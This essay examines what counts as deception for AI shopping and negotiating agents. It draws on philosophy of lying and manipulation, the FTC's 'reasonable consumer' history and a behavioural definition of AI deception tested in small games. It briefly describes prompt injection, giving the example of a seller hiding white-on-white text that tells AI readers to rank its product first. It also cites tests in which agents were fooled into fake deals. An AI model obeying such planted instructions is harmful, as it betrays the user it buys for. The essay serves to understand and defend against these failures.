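# What standard of deception should an AI agent be trained to detect?

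## What is an agent being asked to detect?

An AI shopping agent searches for products, compares offers and places orders on behalf of a user. While a chatbot can recommend a kettle, an agent can also add it to a basket, fill in the delivery address and pay. A negotiating agent exchanges messages about price and terms with a seller or the seller's software. Both kinds of agent spend much of their time reading material written by people with something to sell, some of which is accurate, some flattering and some false. An agent will waste its user's money if it takes all of this material as fact, and can hardly buy anything if it distrusts all of it. Developers who want an agent to catch deception therefore have to decide what counts as deception.

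An agent shopping for an air purifier for a user's bedroom starts with search results, where some sellers have paid for their position. It reads the descriptions, specifications and any stock or discount notices in the listings, as well as reviews, which the seller may have influenced. At the checkout it finds delivery charges, optional extras, boxes that the store has ticked in advance and any subscription terms. Some sellers also use their own agents to answer questions or bargain, and these agents can claim, for instance, that another buyer has offered more.

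Software has some advantages in detecting deception. Law professors Mark Bartholomew and Samuel Becher note in The Regulatory Review's *Consumer Protection Law Was Not Built for Robot Shoppers* that an agent can track price histories, parse terms of service and combine thousands of reviews. They also point out that consumer protection law "assumes that a human is doing the shopping". The legal tests for deception, which in the United States depend on how a reasonable consumer would understand the seller, make the same assumption.

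### Agent shopping in late 2026

Agents already place real orders, though not many. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026), a data page from a company that sells fraud prevention to online stores, put agent orders over the Thanksgiving shopping week at 197 times those of the 2025 peak season. The average agent order was $218, against $98 for direct purchases. These figures cover only Forter's own network of merchants, and the growth started from almost nothing. Landymore's *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (2026) cited a *New York Times* report that the payment processor Stripe recorded $20 million in agent orders between Black Friday and Cyber Monday, equal to about 0.05% of the $40 billion in total orders it handled over the same days a year earlier. International Business Times' *AI Shopping Agents Took Black Friday by Storm* (2026) put agents' share of transactions at under 1%.

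Many more people use AI for shopping advice than trust it to make purchases. The National Retail Federation found that 59% of US shoppers planned to use AI for their Black Friday weekend shopping, according to *What to know before using AI agents for Black Friday shopping* (Bisaha, 2026). *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reported that 54% of adults had used AI for at least one shopping task, while 23% trusted it to handle transactions. The advice still matters commercially. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) reported that visits to US retail sites from AI services rose 91% in a year and ended in a purchase 72% more often than other visits. Adobe counted people who clicked on a link, so its numbers describe recommendations that humans followed. For now, an AI system deceived by a false claim will more often give a bad recommendation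 than make a bad purchase.

How an agent checks out affects what it has to read. ChatGPT and Google's agent buy through commerce protocols, which connect the software directly to the store's checkout. Meta's Muse, xAI's Grok and some other agents use the store's ordinary web pages, clicking and filling in forms as a person would. On Forter's network, 15% of agent orders went through store pages in the week of September 7, 2026, and 80% did in the week of November 23. Muse, which Meta introduced in September, accounted for over half of agent orders by the November week. Most agent purchases on Forter's network therefore go through pages designed to persuade people.

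Some of those pages belong to shops that do not exist. On November 26, 2026, CBS News' *Your AI shopping agent may not spot a fake online store* reported that scammers use AI to convincingly copy real online stores, that shopping agents often cannot tell the copies from the originals, and that AI tools accidentally steer shoppers to them. Focal News' *AI Shopping Bots Can Be Fooled by Fake Online Stores* (2026) reported that Spokeo, a data aggregator, had identified 65 stores imitating 60 brands by mid-November, with copied logos, product photographs and descriptions. It also reported that when users asked the AI search engine Perplexity where to buy Stussy clothing, Perplexity sent them to a site whose address added "us" before the brand's name, and called it the best place to start for authentic goods.

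That example comes from a study by Podqi, a firm that monitors intellectual property infringement. Podqi asked three chatbots about some 151 brands, with questions such as which websites were best for buying them. *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reported that risky sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Of the answers that showed a risky site, 57% recommended it, 34% listed it without comment and 9% warned the shopper away. Podqi did not test purchases, so the study does not show how often an agent with a payment card would have completed the order. Banks are worried about that step too, and a group of them has cautioned that shopping agents could outpace consumer protections (Revell, 2026, *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams*).

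### Terms

A fake shop is easy to classify once someone discovers it, because the whole business is a lie, but most selling is harder to classify, and the terms people use for it overlap.

*Persuasion* is influencing a choice with reasons, information or appeals that the person can weigh. For example, a seller might publish a purifier's noise rating beside a photograph of a sleeping child. *Puffery* is exaggerated praise that ordinary buyers do not take as fact, such as "the best in the world".

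*Deception* means causing someone to hold a false belief. People dispute whether deception requires intent, but consumer law does not require intent. A *misleading claim* is a statement or omission likely to produce a false belief, even if every word is true.

*Manipulation* is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement, and it does not require a false belief. For example, a store that labels its refusal button "No thanks, I don't care about my family's health" manipulates customers without telling them anything untrue. A *dark pattern* is an interface design that steers people into choices they did not intend, such as one that buries the cancellation link several screens deep.

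*Prompt injection* is text that someone places in a page or message so that an AI system treats it as an instruction. For example, a seller might use white text on a white background to tell any AI reader to rank the seller's product first. An instruction is neither true nor false, so an agent that only checks statements against facts would miss it.

One tactic can fall under several of these terms. A countdown clock that restarts whenever it reaches zero is both a misleading claim about a deadline and a dark pattern.

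### Three separate questions

"Can the agent detect deception?" may mean any of three things, and the answers can differ for the same piece of text.

An agent might be asked to detect whether the seller broke the law. That depends on the jurisdiction and on legal tests about typical buyers, regardless of how the particular user or agent interpreted the offer.

Another is whether the practice would mislead the user, which depends on who the user is. An engineer who designs air filters will read a filtration figure differently from a new parent, and a claim that satisfies the law may still mislead a particular user.

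The remaining question is whether the practice misleads the agent itself. In a working sense, a seller misleads an agent when the seller's material leads it to record, report or act on something false as though it were true. This definition can be used without settling whether software holds beliefs. Agents have been misled in this sense in tests. *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (Manic, 2026) bases the figure in its title on 6,156 shopping trips by nine models, and ConsumerAffairs (2026) reported that six of nine models recommended an invented company in at least 94% of runs.

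For a shop that impersonates a famous brand, the answer to all three questions can be yes. In other cases the answers differ. Advertising that appeals to mood or status may sway a user but not the agent. Marketplace's *AI agents that shop for you are changing how retail advertising works* (2026) reported that agents are less susceptible to online ads geared to humans. Hidden instructions may sway the agent but not the user, who never sees them. An agent can also give a doubtful claim no weight in its own ranking but copy it into its summary, giving the user a false belief. And an agent can reach a false conclusion when nobody is deceiving it, for example by misreading centimetres as inches on an honest page.

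These differences matter for training because each question needs different evidence. Lawyers can label examples using statutes and past cases. Researchers have to find out what misleads users by asking people what they took an offer to mean. They can find out what misleads an agent by running it on two versions of a page, one with the claim and one without, and comparing what it buys. A developer who mixes the three sets of labels will train an agent on contradictory lessons, for instance that small print corrects a misleading headline because the agent read it, and that it doesn't because the user would have missed it.

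### An example listing

Suppose a seller advertises an air purifier online in five lines. The facts behind each line are as follows.

- "The world's best purifier." The seller has no particular basis for this.
- "Removes 99.9% of particles." This is true, but only in a small test chamber.
- "Only 2 left." This is false.
- "Free 30-day trial." The trial renews at full price, which the seller states in small print.
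- "9 in 10 customers recommend it." The seller paid the reviewers.

No measurement could confirm or refute the boast that the purifier is the world's best, and most shoppers would discount it. An agent would be wrong to rate the product more highly because of it. But if the agent reported the boast as deceptive, then to be consistent, it would also have to report a great deal of ordinary advertising.

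The seller does have a measurement to support the particle figure, but a machine can clean the air in a small box and make far less difference in a bedroom, where there is much more air and people keep stirring up dust. The agent can't detect this from the line alone. It has to find out where the number came from and how the test was done, then judge whether the result is a useful guide to the user's room.

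The stock notice is false, but nothing on the page shows this. An agent could test it by trying to put three units in the basket or by checking again the next day. It is unclear how much the falsehood matters to an agent, which has no sense of urgency, but a user who reads "only 2 left" in the agent's summary may well hurry.

The seller of the trial has disclosed the renewal, but in small print. An agent that reads the page's text can read small print as easily as a headline, so it may know the terms exactly while a person skimming the page would miss them. Whether the offer is deceptive then depends on whether we judge it by the agent's reading or the person's.

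Nine in ten customers may really have recommended the purifier, but the seller has left out the payment, which would change how much weight a sensible buyer gives to the recommendation. Since the payment isn't disclosed, an agent can at best infer it from signs such as a burst of similarly worded reviews, and it will sometimes be wrong about an honest seller.

### Why accuracy needs a standard

An agent can make two kinds of error when detecting deception. A *false positive* is an honest offer that the agent flags as deceptive, which may lose the user a good purchase and the seller a sale. A *false negative* is a deceptive offer that the agent misses. An agent could avoid all false negatives by flagging every offer, or all false positives by flagging none, so any useful measure of accuracy has to count both. Someone must decide which offers are deceptive before either error can be counted.

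The purifier listing shows how much depends on that decision. Suppose an agent flags the stock notice and the customer figure and passes the other three lines. Under a narrow standard, on which only literally false statements are deceptive, the stock notice is the only deceptive line (assuming the customer figure is arithmetically correct). The agent has caught it but wrongly flagged one honest line, so it is right about four lines out of five. A broad standard, which covers any statement or omission likely to leave a buyer with a false belief, might count every line except the boast as deceptive. The agent would then have two correct flags, two misses and no false flags, so it would be right about three lines out of five. The same behaviour is slightly too suspicious under the narrow standard and too trusting under the broad one, so training would push the agent to flag fewer lines in the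 first case and more in the second.

Published figures on fake shops also depend on what is counted. Focal News reports rates of 15%, 8% and 4% for separate chatbots, and an overall result from Podqi that more than 18% of answers drew on a "fake, infringing or invalid website". No average of the three rates can reach 18%, so the overall figure must rest on a wider category of bad site or a wider set of chatbots. Even the narrower label "risky", as Landymore describes it, covers sellers of knock-off goods as well as impostors posing as real retailers. A shopper who knowingly orders a cheap imitation and receives it has not been deceived, but an agent that helped with the order would still count as having failed.

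## Where does persuasion end and deception begin?

Philosophers and lawyers have proposed many definitions of deception. Most were thinking of one person speaking to another, so their definitions often depend on what the speaker believed or wanted. A shopping agent can read a page's text and code, look up test reports and past prices, and check later for changes, but it can't read the seller's emails and rarely learns how other shoppers understood the page. A definition may therefore classify cases well but still be of little use to an agent.

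### Lying and deceiving

James Edwin Mahon's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) gives the traditional definition of lying as telling someone something that the speaker believes to be false, with the intention that the listener believe it. The statement is still a lie even if it happens to be true or the listener does not believe it.

Deceiving is different in both respects. On the traditional definition, a person deceives by intentionally causing someone to have a false belief, knowing or believing that it is false. An attempt that doesn't produce a false belief is therefore not deception. A person can also deceive without saying anything, for example by wearing a wedding ring while unmarried, or by packing a bag in front of a thief to pretend to be leaving on holiday.

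If the purifier's seller had a full warehouse but wrote "Only 2 left", hoping that shoppers would believe it, the seller lied to all of them and deceived those who believed it. It is less clear what the seller did to an agent. Mahon notes that on the traditional definition of lying, people can't lie to something they take to be a non-person, such as a goldfish or a robot. They can, however, lie to a person through a machine, for example by typing false answers into a bank's cash machine. So a seller who gives an agent a false stock figure may be lying to the user through the agent. The definition of deception is broader and covers anything that can have beliefs.

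Philosophers dispute almost every part of that definition. Thomas Carson argues that someone can deceive without believing their claim is false, as long as they don't believe it is true. Suppose Michael has no idea whether a bridge is safe but convinces Gertrude that it is. If the bridge is in fact dangerous, Michael has deceived her by Carson's definition. This matters for advertising, where copywriters may neither know nor care whether a claim is true.

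Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan define deception much more broadly. They include keeping someone from learning a truth and allowing someone to go on believing a falsehood, and they don't require intent. By their definition, the purifier's seller deceives buyers just by keeping quiet about paying the reviewers. Mahon replies that hiding a fact may leave people ignorant without giving them a false belief. On his narrower view, the silence is deceptive only if buyers come to believe that the reviewers were independent, as many probably would.

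Bargaining is a hard case for all of these definitions. A negotiator who says "That is the highest I can go" often could go higher. Carson argues that when two hardened negotiators both expect such statements, neither is vouching for their truth, so neither lies. Roy Sorensen calls the same statement a barefaced lie. A negotiating agent that flagged every false statement about a price limit would flag much ordinary haggling, but to excuse such statements it would have to know what both sides expect.

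### Misleading with true words

In Mahon's example, John asks his girlfriend Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. Mary answers that Valentino has been sick with mononucleosis for two weeks. This is true, but she had a date with him the night before. Philosophers call such a statement a *palter*. Mary has not lied, but she has deceived John if he concludes that she hasn't seen Valentino this week. The purifier's "Removes 99.9% of particles" can work the same way, because the figure is true of a test chamber but the shopper is thinking of a bedroom.

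People have long argued about whether paltering is morally better than lying. Defenders of paltering say that the listener draws the false conclusion and so shares responsibility for it. Jennifer Saul, in *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said* (2012), argues that choosing misleading words over a lie does not generally make a deception better. In one of her examples, a cook wants to kill a guest who has a severe peanut allergy. He cooks with peanut oil and assures the guest, truthfully, that there are no peanuts in the food. It would be strange to think better of him for his careful wording.

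Saul's argument is persuasive for shopping too. A user whose purifier can't clean the bedroom has lost the same amount of money whether the seller lied or misled them with true statements. The user could have asked how the seller measured the figure, but people use agents partly to avoid asking such questions.

Saul's definition of lying is still useful to an agent. As Mahon reports it in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the definition excludes hyperbole and applies only when speakers believe they are vouching for the truth of what they say. Sellers plausibly vouch for the figures in a specification table but not for a slogan over a photograph. An agent can see where a claim appears on the page, which is some evidence of how seriously the seller means it.

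### Manipulation

Some sales tactics seem wrong even though they leave nobody with a false belief. Sunstein (2015) argues in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* that influence becomes manipulation when it fails to "sufficiently engage" people's ability to think a choice over, and that the further it falls short, the more manipulative it is. He deliberately leaves the meaning of "sufficiently" open. Subliminal advertising is clearly manipulative, a sign warning of deer on a remote road clearly isn't, and a vivid presentation of a mortgage's advantages is borderline.

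The idea that manipulation bypasses reason is hard to apply without specifying how much reason must be bypassed, as Robert Noggle explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018). If manipulation has to bypass reason completely, then nagging and guilt trips don't qualify, because their targets can still think. If any non-rational influence is enough, then dressing up for a job interview is manipulative.

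*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence. Persuasion appeals openly to a person's power to decide, and coercion removes the acceptable alternatives. Manipulation covertly exploits a person's weaknesses to steer the decision, often but not always by creating false beliefs. This definition fits a box the store has ticked in advance, which shoppers tend to overlook. It fits less well with the refusal button that shames shoppers about their family's health, because the shaming is openly visible. An agent can find the ticked box in the page's code even if shoppers miss it, so to apply this definition it must work out what a person looking at the screen would notice.

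Noggle's own account, first published in 1996, treats manipulation as an attempt to put someone into a faulty mental state. A belief is faulty if it is false. Attention is faulty if the person dwells on something that matters little to the choice, and an emotion is faulty if it doesn't suit the situation. Deception is then the kind of manipulation that works on beliefs. The refusal button counts as manipulation because it tries to make people feel guilty for declining a purifier, which is no reason to feel guilty.

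Philosophers who favour this approach disagree about how to decide what is faulty. Noggle and Claudia Mills go by the influencer's own view, so a seller who makes a customer feel guilty is not manipulating them if he sincerely thinks the guilt is deserved. Jason Hanna uses an objective standard. His version would be much easier for an agent to apply, because the agent can compare a claim or a warning with the facts without knowing what the seller thought. Neither version easily accounts for nagging, which can wear people down without giving them any faulty belief or feeling.

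### Inferring intent from behaviour

Computer scientists have tried to define deception without looking inside anyone's mind. Francis Rhys Ward, Tom Everitt, Francesca Toni and Francesco Belardinelli proposed a definition that infers beliefs and intentions from what a system does and what it would do in other circumstances. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restated the definition and tested it in two small games. It has these parts:

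- The target *believes* a claim if it acts as though it had observed that the claim was true, and would have acted differently had it observed that the claim was false.
- The sender *intends* a result if the result is its reason for acting as it does. Roughly, if the result were guaranteed anyway, the sender would be willing to act differently.
- The sender *deceives* the target about a claim if it intentionally causes the target's decision, the target falsely believes the claim, and the sender does not believe it.

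In one of the games, a signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. Only the signaller knows which it is. The signaller chooses to defend or retreat, and the target sees this choice before deciding whether to attack. The target scores 1 for attacking a weak signaller or leaving a strong one alone. The signaller scores 2 for avoiding an attack, plus 1 for defending if strong or retreating if weak.

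If a weak signaller retreats, the target attacks, and the signaller scores 1. If the signaller defends, it passes for strong, the target holds back, and the signaller scores 2. So the signaller always defends. The target does best by attacking only signallers that retreat, since nine in ten of those that defend are strong.

A weak signaller that defends meets all the conditions for deception. The target holds back, just as it would if it had seen that the signaller was strong, and it would have attacked if it had seen weakness. By the definition, the target therefore falsely believes that the signaller is strong. The signaller also meets the test for intent. If the target were certain not to attack, the weak signaller would retreat and score 3 instead of 2, so it defends only to prevent the attack. Finally, the signaller does not believe that it is strong, in the behavioural sense, because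 it would defend whether it was strong or weak.

To apply this to "Only 2 left", an agent would need to know how the seller would behave in situations that may never arise. It can partly test whether the notice changes with the stock by coming back over several days, since a notice that never changes probably doesn't depend on the stock. But to tell whether the seller would drop the notice if shoppers were going to buy anyway, the agent would need to know the seller's alternatives and what the seller gains from each. Sahbane and colleagues could compute the answer because they had written the games. Their program checked every possible situation against a policy they already knew to be honest, and they caution that such a check may be intractable in larger problems.

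Their experiments also show why a standard has to distinguish deception from other influence. In the other game, only the sender could see a number that the target had to guess, and the sender usually earned most by helping the target guess correctly. One training method prevented deception by stopping the sender from influencing the target at all, and the sender learned nothing. Another blocked only deceptive policies, and the sender learned to report the number honestly. A shopping agent that treated all influence as suspect would similarly have to ignore a seller's accurate specifications along with the false ones.

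### Three legal tests

Klass (2012), in *Meaning, Purpose, and Cause in the Law of Deception*, sorts laws against deception by what a court has to find out. Some laws depend on what a person said and whether it was true. Others depend on what the person was trying to do, and others on how a practice is likely to affect people's beliefs. An advertiser who knowingly publishes a falsehood that misleads many buyers could violate all three kinds of law.

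What a statement communicates depends on more than its literal words. Klass draws on the philosopher Paul Grice, who observed that listeners assume a speaker is being truthful, relevant and as informative as the conversation requires, and fill in unstated meanings accordingly. In one case, the buyer of an oil storage facility repeatedly asked Texaco about leaks, and Texaco disclosed one. An appeals court held that this disclosure could imply that Texaco knew of no others. The same assumptions explain why listeners don't take vague, extravagant praise, or puffery, as a statement of fact, and courts treat it in roughly the same way.

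An agent is fairly well placed to apply this test. It has the words and their context, and language models are good at working out what people ordinarily mean. If the purifier page shows a sleeping child beside the 99.9% figure, the agent can infer that the seller is implying the figure applies to bedrooms. It still has to find out whether this is true, and the evidence may not be public.

Tests of purpose are much harder for an agent to apply. In an English case from 1813, a ship's owner kept it afloat so that the buyer would not discover its rotten hull. The owner could do this without saying anything false. Klass points out that leaving the ship in the water because the dry dock was full would not have been concealment. A buyer on the quay would have seen the same thing in both cases. Likewise, a store with a broken inventory feed and a store that invents shortages can show identical stock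 notices. Courts can order companies to hand over documents and can question witnesses, yet Klass still thinks relatively few acts have a provably wrongful purpose. A buyer's agent can do neither. There may not even be a single purpose to find if a copywriter, a marketing manager and page-testing software each contributed to the line.

Tests of likely effect avoid this problem. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, gave about 800 recent mortgage customers one of two disclosure forms and tested what they understood. The agency could conclude that one format informed people better without deciding whether the other was false or what its writers intended. But Klass argues that such tests are practical only for things that recur in much the same form across many transactions, because studies are expensive and sellers need specific rules in advance. Studies would therefore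 suit a checkout page that thousands of people see, but not a message that a seller's AI writes for a single negotiation. An agent can't survey shoppers in the middle of a purchase, so it would have to rely on existing research on similar designs.

### Two advertising claims compared

The table applies these accounts to two lines from the purifier listing. It assumes the seller knows that the 99.9% figure comes from a small test chamber and doesn't say so on the page.

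| Account | "The world's best purifier" | "Removes 99.9% of particles" | What the agent would need to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying (traditional) | No, unless the seller thinks it false and wants buyers to believe it | No, because the seller believes the statement | The seller's beliefs and intentions |
| Deception (traditional) | Rarely, since few buyers believe it | Yes, if the seller wants buyers to expect this in a room and they do | The seller's intentions and the buyer's beliefs |
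| Deception without intent (Chisholm and Feehan) | Rarely, for the same reason | Yes, if buyers expect this in a room | The buyer's beliefs |
| Manipulation as too little appeal to deliberation | Probably not, since buyers can easily discount it | Borderline: it offers a reason but omits a fact needed to weigh it | How the buyer decides |
| Manipulation as hidden influence | No, since the boasting is obvious | Arguably, if the seller exploits an omission that buyers won't notice | What the buyer would notice |
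| Manipulation as a faulty mental state | Rarely | Yes on Hanna's version, if buyers form a false belief | The facts and the buyer's state of mind |
| Behavioural definition (Ward and co-authors) | No, unless buyers act on it as fact | Yes, if buyers act on the false belief and the seller makes the claim for that reason | What both sides would do in other situations |
| Legal test of what the seller said | No, too vague to be a statement of fact | Yes, if the page implies a room | The context and the test conditions |
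| Legal test of purpose | Yes, if the seller meant it to deceive | Yes, if the seller meant it to deceive | The seller's purpose |
| Legal test of likely effect | Only if research shows that buyers take it as fact | Yes, if research shows that buyers expect this in a room | Research on buyers |

The boast passes most of the tests. The main exception is that some US courts, Klass reports, have refused to excuse sales talk when the seller intended it to deceive. The particle figure is more disputed. Those who require a believed falsehood would allow it. It fails most of the other tests under some condition, which may concern the seller's aims, the buyer's understanding or the meaning of the page. An agent can largely work out the page's meaning by reading, but not the seller's aims or the buyer's understanding.

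### A true appeal to fear

Suppose wildfire smoke has settled over a town. On a product page for an air purifier, the seller shows a child coughing in bed, states accurately that fine smoke particles can harm children's lungs, and adds "Protect them tonight". If the purifier works as described, nobody forms a false belief, so the page is not deceptive under any account of deception that requires one.

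Accounts of manipulation differ on this appeal. It is hard to call it hidden influence, because it is in full view. For Sunstein, the answer depends on whether the page gives parents a fair chance to think. The opening examples in Sunstein's paper include frightening pictures on cigarette packets, but Noggle writes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that such pictures are not obviously manipulative, even when they tell people nothing new.

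On the faulty-state account, the question is whether the fear is proportionate to the danger, and in this town it is. If the seller showed the same page to parents in a place with clean air, every word could still be true, but the fear would be out of proportion. This is the most useful answer for an agent, because the agent can look up local air readings and the purifier's capacity even though it can't tell how frightened its user will be.

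### A falsehood that nobody intended

Now suppose the seller uses an AI system to write its product pages, and the system adds "Used in 40 hospitals". No hospital uses the purifier, and nobody at the company requested or read the line. Shoppers who believe the line are as badly misinformed as if the seller had made it up, but no person has lied or intentionally deceived anyone.

Under the behavioural definition, it matters how the line got there. If the software made a mistake, and would have written the same line whatever shoppers did, it did not intend to influence them. Suppose instead that the software tries thousands of versions of the page and keeps those that sell best. It keeps the hospital line because shoppers respond to it. If they would buy anyway, the line would give that version no advantage. This looks like intent in the behavioural sense, though no human had that intent. Whether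 the software also meets the condition of not believing the claim depends on how it would behave if the claim were true.

Noggle's survey in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes several ways of handling such cases. One is to drop the requirement of intent, another is to keep it and conclude that software can't manipulate, and a third is to say that software manipulates only in a looser sense. Another option is to hold the designer responsible for not taking enough care. In *Learning About Deception From Lawyers*, Shiffrin (2019) similarly argues that philosophers should recognise negligent deception, as the law often does. A seller who publishes whatever its software writes without checking it seems a good example. Insisting on intent is the least attractive option for commerce, since a company could then avoid any charge of deception by letting software write its claims and deliberately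 not reading them.

### Does the seller's intent matter?

On any of these views, a seller who invents a shortage to hurry buyers, and succeeds, is deceiving or manipulating them, and a seller who plainly states an accurate noise rating is doing neither. The views differ on whether true words can deceive, whether influence can be wrong without a false belief, and whether the seller has to intend the result.

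A literal standard, under which an agent checks only whether a seller's words are true, would miss much of what the agent is there to catch, because buyers rely on what a page conveys. It would pass the particle figure, for example. The best argument for a literal standard is that it is predictable, since sellers know in advance what they may say and two agents reading the same sentence should usually agree about it.

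The case for including manipulation in the standard is that people can lose money to a guilt trip or a checkbox they overlooked without believing anything false. But Sunstein suggests that the law rarely polices manipulation because it takes so many forms. An agent that reported every emotional appeal would report much of advertising. It seems better to keep manipulation separate from deception and focus on designs with a known effect, such as pre-ticked boxes.

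A standard based on intent has advantages, even though it is difficult for agents to apply. It separates dishonest sellers from mistaken ones, which matters if an accusation could drive away a business's customers. As Klass argues, a rule against acting with a deceptive purpose also covers new tricks automatically, whereas no objective definition can list every deceptive act in advance.

The argument for judging a claim by its effects is that the user's loss is the same whether or not the seller meant to mislead, and that an agent can actually find evidence about meanings, facts and typical reactions. This is the stronger argument for an agent whose job is to protect a buyer. The agent can tell its user that the 99.9% figure comes from a small test chamber and is weak evidence of how the product performs in a bedroom. It doesn't need to know the seller's motives to do that, though it would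 before calling the seller a liar.

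## How did the law settle on the reasonable consumer?

An agent that judges a seller's claims by their likely effect still has to know whose reaction counts, because almost any claim will mislead some buyers but not others. American regulators and judges have argued about this since the 1930s. They began by protecting nearly every buyer, however gullible, and by 1984 the regulators had settled on using a hypothetical buyer who acts reasonably as the standard.

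The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) takes its authority from a 1914 statute against "unfair methods of competition". In 1931 the Supreme Court held that the statute covered only practices that hurt a competitor. Congress added "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in 1938 so that the FTC could also act when a practice harmed only consumers. Congress chose not to define "deceptive" and left the agency and the courts to work out the meaning case by case (Karns, 1988, *The Federal Trade Commission's Evolving Deception Policy*).

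### The trusting and the credulous

In the 1930s, salesmen for the encyclopedia company Standard Education Society told people they had been chosen, as well-connected members of their community, to receive a free set in return for the use of their names in advertising. Customers would pay only for a loose-leaf updating service, at $69.50, which the salesmen said was reduced from $150 or even $200. That was actually the regular price of the books and the service together.

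The FTC ordered the company to stop. An appeals court struck out the part of the order about "free" books because it could not believe that a buyer would be "fatuous enough to be misled". In *FTC v. Standard Education Society* (1937), the Supreme Court restored it. Justice Hugo Black wrote that citizens have no duty to suspect the people they do business with, and that "Laws are made to protect the trusting, as well as the suspicious." He also pointed to the testimony of teachers, doctors, college professors and business people from ten states. It was clear from this evidence that the scheme had worked on its victims, and that the appeals judges had guessed wrong about what a sensible buyer would believe.

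Charles of the Ritz, a cosmetics company, sold about $1 million worth of "Rejuvenescence Cream" between 1934 and 1939. The cream was a make-up foundation, but in its advertisements the company promised skin with the "texture of youth" and told customers "Your face need know no drought years". Two medical experts testified that nothing known to medicine could rejuvenate skin. The company kept its formula secret and called no expert to contradict them. It argued that "rejuvenescence" was only a fanciful name, and that no straight-thinking person would expect a cream to restore youth.

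Judge Charles Clark (1944), in *Charles of the Ritz Distributors Corp. v. Federal Trade Commission*, rejected that defence. Quoting an older case, he wrote that the statute protects "that vast multitude which includes the ignorant, the unthinking and the credulous". A dermatologist had testified that the average woman, after hearing so much about vitamins and hormones, might take the cream for a modern miracle. But the FTC didn't have to produce a single deceived customer, because the test at the time required only a "capacity to deceive".

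The same court soon applied this reasoning to an extreme case. Clairol advertised that its hair dye coloured hair permanently. This was true of the hair it touched, but new hair grew in its natural colour. Judge Thomas Swan (1944), in *Gelb v. Federal Trade Commission*, thought it "scarcely possible" that anyone would expect a dye to colour hair that hadn't grown yet. The FTC had found one witness who, after "much prodding", agreed that "permanent" might mean never having to dye again, although she knew better. Swan upheld the FTC's order on this point anyway, citing the Supreme Court's remark about the trusting.

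The ruling had little effect on Clairol, because the company could still say that the dye permanently coloured the hair people applied it to. Swan also struck out the FTC's ban on saying that the dye "reconditions" hair, since a chemist and many users had testified that it left hair soft or glossy. The court closely examined whether a claim was false but barely considered whether any sensible person would misread it.

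Judges kept quoting the line about the credulous for years. In *Harsam Distributors v. Federal Trade Commission* (1959), the label on a perfume read "Perfume Essence – Compounded in France". People in the trade might have known that only the essence came from France, but the court would not assume that the average purchaser did.

### Danish pastry

Heinz Kirchner sold Swim-Ezy, a thin inflatable swimming aid worn under a swimsuit, by mail from Pasadena. He said in magazine advertisements that it was invisible, let non-swimmers "swim instantly", made anyone "unsinkable", and made poor swimmers "look like champions".

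In the record of the case (FTC, 1963), the hearing examiner objected to three claims in a single advertisement and allowed a fourth. He found "unsinkable" false because the device helped people float but did not keep everyone from sinking. He allowed "swim instantly" as harmless puffing because the device was some help to people learning to swim. The line about champions went too far, in his view, since even a competent swimmer doesn't look like a champion. He also objected to "invisible", because a device with enough air to be useful made a visible bulge.

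The commissioners disagreed with him about "invisible" because they thought few buyers would take the word literally. They wrote that an advertiser is not liable for every misconception, "however outlandish", among "the foolish or feeble-minded". For example, some people may believe that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark, but an American baker can still use the name. A claim does not become deceptive just because "an insignificant and unrepresentative segment" of its audience unreasonably misunderstands it. The FTC (1983) quoted this passage twenty years later in its *Policy Statement on Deception*.

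Kirchner still lost on "unsinkable", and he appealed. In *Heinz W. Kirchner v. Federal Trade Commission*, Judge Madden (1964) wrote that even if the device kept most users afloat, Kirchner could not tell everyone that it would keep them afloat, because the consequences for the others "might be tragic". Kirchner wanted to put a warning in the package instead of in the advertisement. Madden replied that buyers might not read it, and that those who did would learn the truth only after paying.

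The two halves of the case are consistent if the size of the misled group matters less as the possible harm grows. People who wrongly believe they can't sink may drown, but they lose almost nothing by being wrong about where a pastry comes from.

### How many misled buyers are enough?

An "insignificant" group doesn't count, but the FTC has never set a number at which a group becomes significant. *Consumer Miscomprehension as a Challenge to FTC Prosecutions of Deceptive Advertising* (Preston and Richards, 1986) collected the figures from past cases.

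In 1952 the FTC acted against Rhodes Pharmacal, which advertised an aspirin-based product for arthritis. A survey found that 9% of people saw the alleged false claim in its advertising, and the agency held that this figure alone would have been enough. In a 1964 case about inflated price tickets on Benrus watches, the figure was 14%. In 1972 the tyre company Firestone tried to defend its safety claims with a survey in which 85% of people had not seen the alleged meaning. The appeals court found it hard to overturn the agency's decision if the advertisement misled 15%, or even 10%, of buyers. The FTC dropped a separate allegation against Firestone because only 1.4% of people saw the claim.

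Preston and Richards found that the percentages in later cases were typically higher, such as 62% to 65% in a case against Sun Oil. The older decisions therefore show how low a percentage the FTC could rely on, not the percentage it usually had. Even so, a developer who labelled a claim honest because most people understood it correctly would be applying a far more lenient rule than the FTC's.

### The 1983 statement

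James C. Miller III, who became FTC chairman in 1981, wanted a narrower rule. He told Congress in 1982 that the definition of deception was still unclear after 44 years, and that businesses didn't know what they were allowed to do. As Karns recounts, Miller complained that the agency forbade practices that could benefit most consumers because those practices might mislead "an unreasonable few". If sellers feared that any claim could get them into trouble, they would publish less information, and buyers would know less about their alternatives.

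Congress did not enact Miller's definition. A House committee asked the FTC for an account of how it applied the existing law, and in October 1983 the agency sent its *Policy Statement on Deception*, over the dissent of two commissioners. The committee rejected it as neither definitive nor neutral. Miller's majority went on to use it anyway. The test has three elements:

- *Likely to mislead.* The seller makes a representation, leaves something out or engages in a practice that is likely to mislead. The FTC doesn't have to show that it actually misled anyone.
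- *Reasonable consumer.* The FTC judges the effect on a consumer "acting reasonably in the circumstances".
- *Materiality.* The representation, omission or practice is likely to affect the consumer's choice or conduct regarding the product.

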